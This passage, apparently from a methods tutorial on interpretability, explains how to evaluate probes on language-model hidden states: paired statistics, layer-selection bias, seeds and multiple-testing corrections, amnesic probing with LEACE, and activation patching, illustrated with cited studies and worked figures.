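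Suppose that on 200 items the re-trained probe scores 78% and the frozen one 70%. Only the re-trained probe gets 30 of the items right, and only the frozen one gets another 14 right. The 8-point gap has a standard error of 3.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would raise the standard error to 4.4 points, and the interval would include zero.

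Varying the probe is most useful when the first one scores perfectly at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a linear probe on the full hidden state of Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, was right every time at all 32 layers, so its accuracy didn't distinguish between them. A much weaker probe, which read only the state's position along one direction, was informative mainly in layers 0 to 15. That range included layer 5, where interventions had their effect, but the weaker probe didn't single it out.

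*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats its results as relative to the decoder, so it doesn't have to settle the dispute over simple and expressive probes. This seems the right approach for comparing layers. If two layers keep their order under every probe the researcher tries, the dispute doesn't affect the conclusion, and if the order changes, the researcher should report the change.

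### The cost of picking the best layer

Suppose that a test set has 100 items, half in each class, and that the probes have learned nothing. Each probe's accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean. If the model has 32 layers and the probes' errors are independent, the best layer will therefore average

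$$50\% + 2.07\times 5\% \approx 60\%$$

If no layer carried task information, the best layer's position would be random, so a different layer would probably score highest on a second test set. With 1,000 test items, the highest accuracy would average about 53%.

Real layers aren't independent. Neighbouring hidden states are similar, so their probes tend to get the same items right. If the scores of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$, part of the luck is common to all layers and moves the whole curve up or down. Only the rest affects which layer comes first, and the best layer averages

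$$50\% + 2.07\times 5\%\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$ this is about 55%.

A separate validation set removes the bias. The researcher picks the layer with the highest validation score and reports only that layer's test score. Luck on the test items doesn't affect the choice, so useless probes average 50% again. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer using only the training set. It splits the training data into five parts, keeping paired examples together, and takes the earliest layer with the best average score on the held-out parts.

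Researchers with small data sets need nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on many splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used 50 splits of 444 programming tasks. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 splits, followed by layer 29 in 13. The score averaged over the splits is a fair estimate, but the data are not enough to establish which layer is best.

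Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of choosing the layer on the test set instead of the validation set. They drew 36 curves from six models of brain recordings, each with trained and with random weights, on three data sets. Choosing on the test set raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the curves, an intermediate layer appeared better than the output layer when the choice was made on the test set, but worse when it was made on the validation set.

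Selecting the layer by test score made an apparent advantage almost inevitable, because the output layer is one of the candidates and the best test score can't be lower than the output layer's. Selecting on validation data instead can lower the score, both because it removes the benefit of luck on the test set and because validation scores can favor a layer that really is worse. For one model on recordings from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, the best layer on the test set beat the output layer by only 0.006, while the layer chosen on validation data fell 0.139 below it. The test data came from four people, and validation scores from other people may be a poor guide to the best layer for them, so luck on the test set may not account for the whole 0.145 difference between the two selected layers.

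Other papers found a small bias. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared 12 layers per model and found that selecting on the test set raised average scores by 0.001 to 0.019. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports a negligible bias, but the search it describes varies the number of dimensions the probe reads, not the layer. A large test set and similar layers keep the bias small, but a researcher can't know in advance whether it will be, and setting aside a validation set takes little effort.

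### Seeds, intervals and many tests

Repeating a run with a new random seed helps only if the seed changes something relevant. A regularized linear probe on fixed hidden states and a fixed split gives the same result every time, so a spread of zero over ten seeds doesn't measure how precise that result is. Jeon and colleagues therefore distinguish seeds that draw a new split from seeds that change only a network's starting weights.

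An untrained copy of the network is a common baseline, but its score depends on its random initial weights. In the reported experiments, two such copies differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. A trained network that beats one untrained copy by 0.03 may not beat another.

Researchers should compute confidence intervals using the same groups as the split. Ten test items about one person provide less information than ten independent items, so researchers should resample people rather than items. For Yen this made almost no difference, because the 67 positive examples came from 63 people.

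A curve over layers also involves many tests. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 21 layers with no task information would produce about one false discovery on average. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Yen compared a probe with random directions on new data. At layer 18, the probe beat them with a p-value of 0.046, which the correction raised to 0.93. Only the last layer's result remained significant after correction, and only under two of three ways of drawing the random directions.

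### Properties that the model doesn't need

The steps so far concern what a readout can find, which can include properties the model doesn't need, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some networks, every sentence in the training pairs was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on one such network still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The relevant verbs in the test sentences were new, so the probes couldn't have memorized them.

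The main objection is that the networks started with word vectors from earlier training on a large text collection, for which tense was useful. In a related comparison with ordinary training pairs, random starting vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random vectors, the networks trained only on the past tense still scored about the same as their counterparts, at 63.1% and 63.8%. So a probe's score doesn't depend on whether the task needs the property, but most of the 83% came from the word vectors' earlier training. Pre-training a large language model can make use of almost any property of text, so it is much harder to name a property that the model doesn't need.

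Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task on strings of letters, in which the letter "c" appeared at random and had nothing to do with the answer. Probes detected the letter well above chance, but did worse on networks with smaller hidden states. This suggests that a network discards irrelevant information mainly when it has limited capacity.

### Removing a property

To test whether a model uses a property, a researcher can remove it from the hidden states and check whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fit a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the property. They then replace each hidden state $h$ with $Ph$, where $P$ is a projection satisfying $WP = 0$, so the classifier's output no longer depends on the hidden state. They repeat this with new classifiers until none does noticeably better than always guessing the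 most common class, then run the rest of the model on the altered states. For comparison, they remove the same number of random directions.

BERT, which predicts words in a text, was right 94% of the time when the word was visible in its input. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered its accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. Probes also identified with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information from the last layer did not lower BERT's accuracy.

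The layers where probes read information most accurately also differed from those where the model relied on it most. Removing part-of-speech information harmed BERT's predictions of masked words most around layers 3 and 12, but probes read that information accurately only towards the last layers.

The main objection is that the method removes far more than the property. Each round deletes one direction per class, and grammatical relations have 41 classes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They needed 779 projections for these relations, but BERT's hidden states have only 768 entries. Removing that many random directions leaves practically nothing. They also compared the original method with two gentler ones. Mean projection removes one direction per class, computed from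 class averages. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use while changing the states little. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

| Property removed | Original method | As many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
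| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. With the gentler methods, removing equally many random directions lowered BERT's score by less than half a point. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. Removing grammatical relations lowered its score by 7 to 15 points, whereas Elazar and colleagues had reported a drop of 87.

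Better methods don't solve the problem of correlated properties. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) constructed a case that made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended concept, but the probe still gave some weight to other features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found features that strongly affected a probe's output but had no effect on the model's behaviour.

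Removing a property from a layer may also have no effect even though the model uses that property, because later layers may restore it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The information may also survive in a nonlinear form. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing the directions that probes had found for Sudoku and maze puzzles had about as little effect as removing random directions, while interventions on the whole hidden state had much larger effects.

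### Swapping hidden states

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the hidden states from a run on the second prompt, then runs the model on the first prompt and overwrites the state at one layer and position with the saved one. The researcher then checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". Repeating this for each layer gives a curve showing where the swap affects the output.

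The choice of positions affects that curve. If the researcher replaced the states at every position of a layer, all later layers would compute exactly what they computed in the other run, and the answer would change completely at any depth. To distinguish between layers, the researcher has to replace the states at only some of the positions.

The direction of the swap also determines what it tests. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs two components together, restoring either alone does nothing, but damaging either breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the answer, but damaging only one doesn't break it.

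*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) used patching to check a probe's curve across layers. The model had to infer how expert its conversation partner was. Probes read this best at layer 8, but patching had no effect there and began to change the output only near layer 36. This delay disappeared when the conversation stated the partner's expertise. The finding applies only to the part of the states that the study swapped, not to everything in layer 8, because whatever layer 36 contains must have passed through layer 8 in some form.

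The main objection to patching is that it reveals only what differs between the chosen prompts. Swapping activations between a prompt about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre can't detect a component that only makes the answer a city. Patching also transfers every difference between the prompts, so an effect doesn't prove that the probed property caused it. Backup components can hide an effect too. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which later components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed.

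Swapping only one direction or a few would isolate the property better, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that searching for the most effective directions can produce illusory features. Swapping these changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The paper recommends searching in the residual stream and confirming the result with other tests.

### Reading the two scores together

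A probe's score should count as high only if it is clearly above the best baseline, since chance is often too easy to beat. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict the length of Llama's answers to mathematics problems from its hidden states before it had written anything. A constant guess was off by 59 tokens on average and the probe by 42. A regression on the words and length of the prompt was off by 51, so only about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess went beyond what the regression could predict from the text.

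| Frozen readout | Re-trained readout | What a researcher may say | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The information is available in the reference layer's format | Patch or remove it to see whether the model uses it |
| Low | High | A probe can learn to read the property from this layer, but the reference readout can't | Control tasks and text baselines, then a transfer matrix and a test of use |
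| High | Low | The information is available, and the re-trained probe failed to learn it | More training data, a start from the frozen parameters, and the same loss and score for both |
| Low | Low | Neither readout found the information | A stronger probe, other token positions, and proof that both readouts work at some layer |

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow chains of relations between entities. The models' own output heads, used as frozen probes, scored highly at reading the intermediate entities. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers swapped in hidden states from a chain with a different starting point. On 64 chains of 14 steps, a swap at the fifth position produced the altered chain's answer 73% of the time, so the model was using the information that the probe had read.

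Results are hardest to interpret when the frozen probe scores low and the re-trained probe scores high, because the re-trained probe may have found the information in another format or computed part of what the later layers normally compute. Before accepting the low frozen score, the researcher should check whether the frozen probe ranks the examples correctly but has a misplaced threshold, or scores well below chance. In either case, its output carries information about the answer.

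If a frozen probe scores high at a layer where a re-trained probe scores low, as with Nadaf's capitals, the low score is due to the re-trained probe or its data, not the layer. The re-trained probe's scores at every other layer may be unreliable too.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, low scores from both probes can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak. Patching can help decide which, by swapping the states at that layer and position between two prompts that differ only in the property. If the answer changes accordingly, the information is there in a form that neither probe can use.
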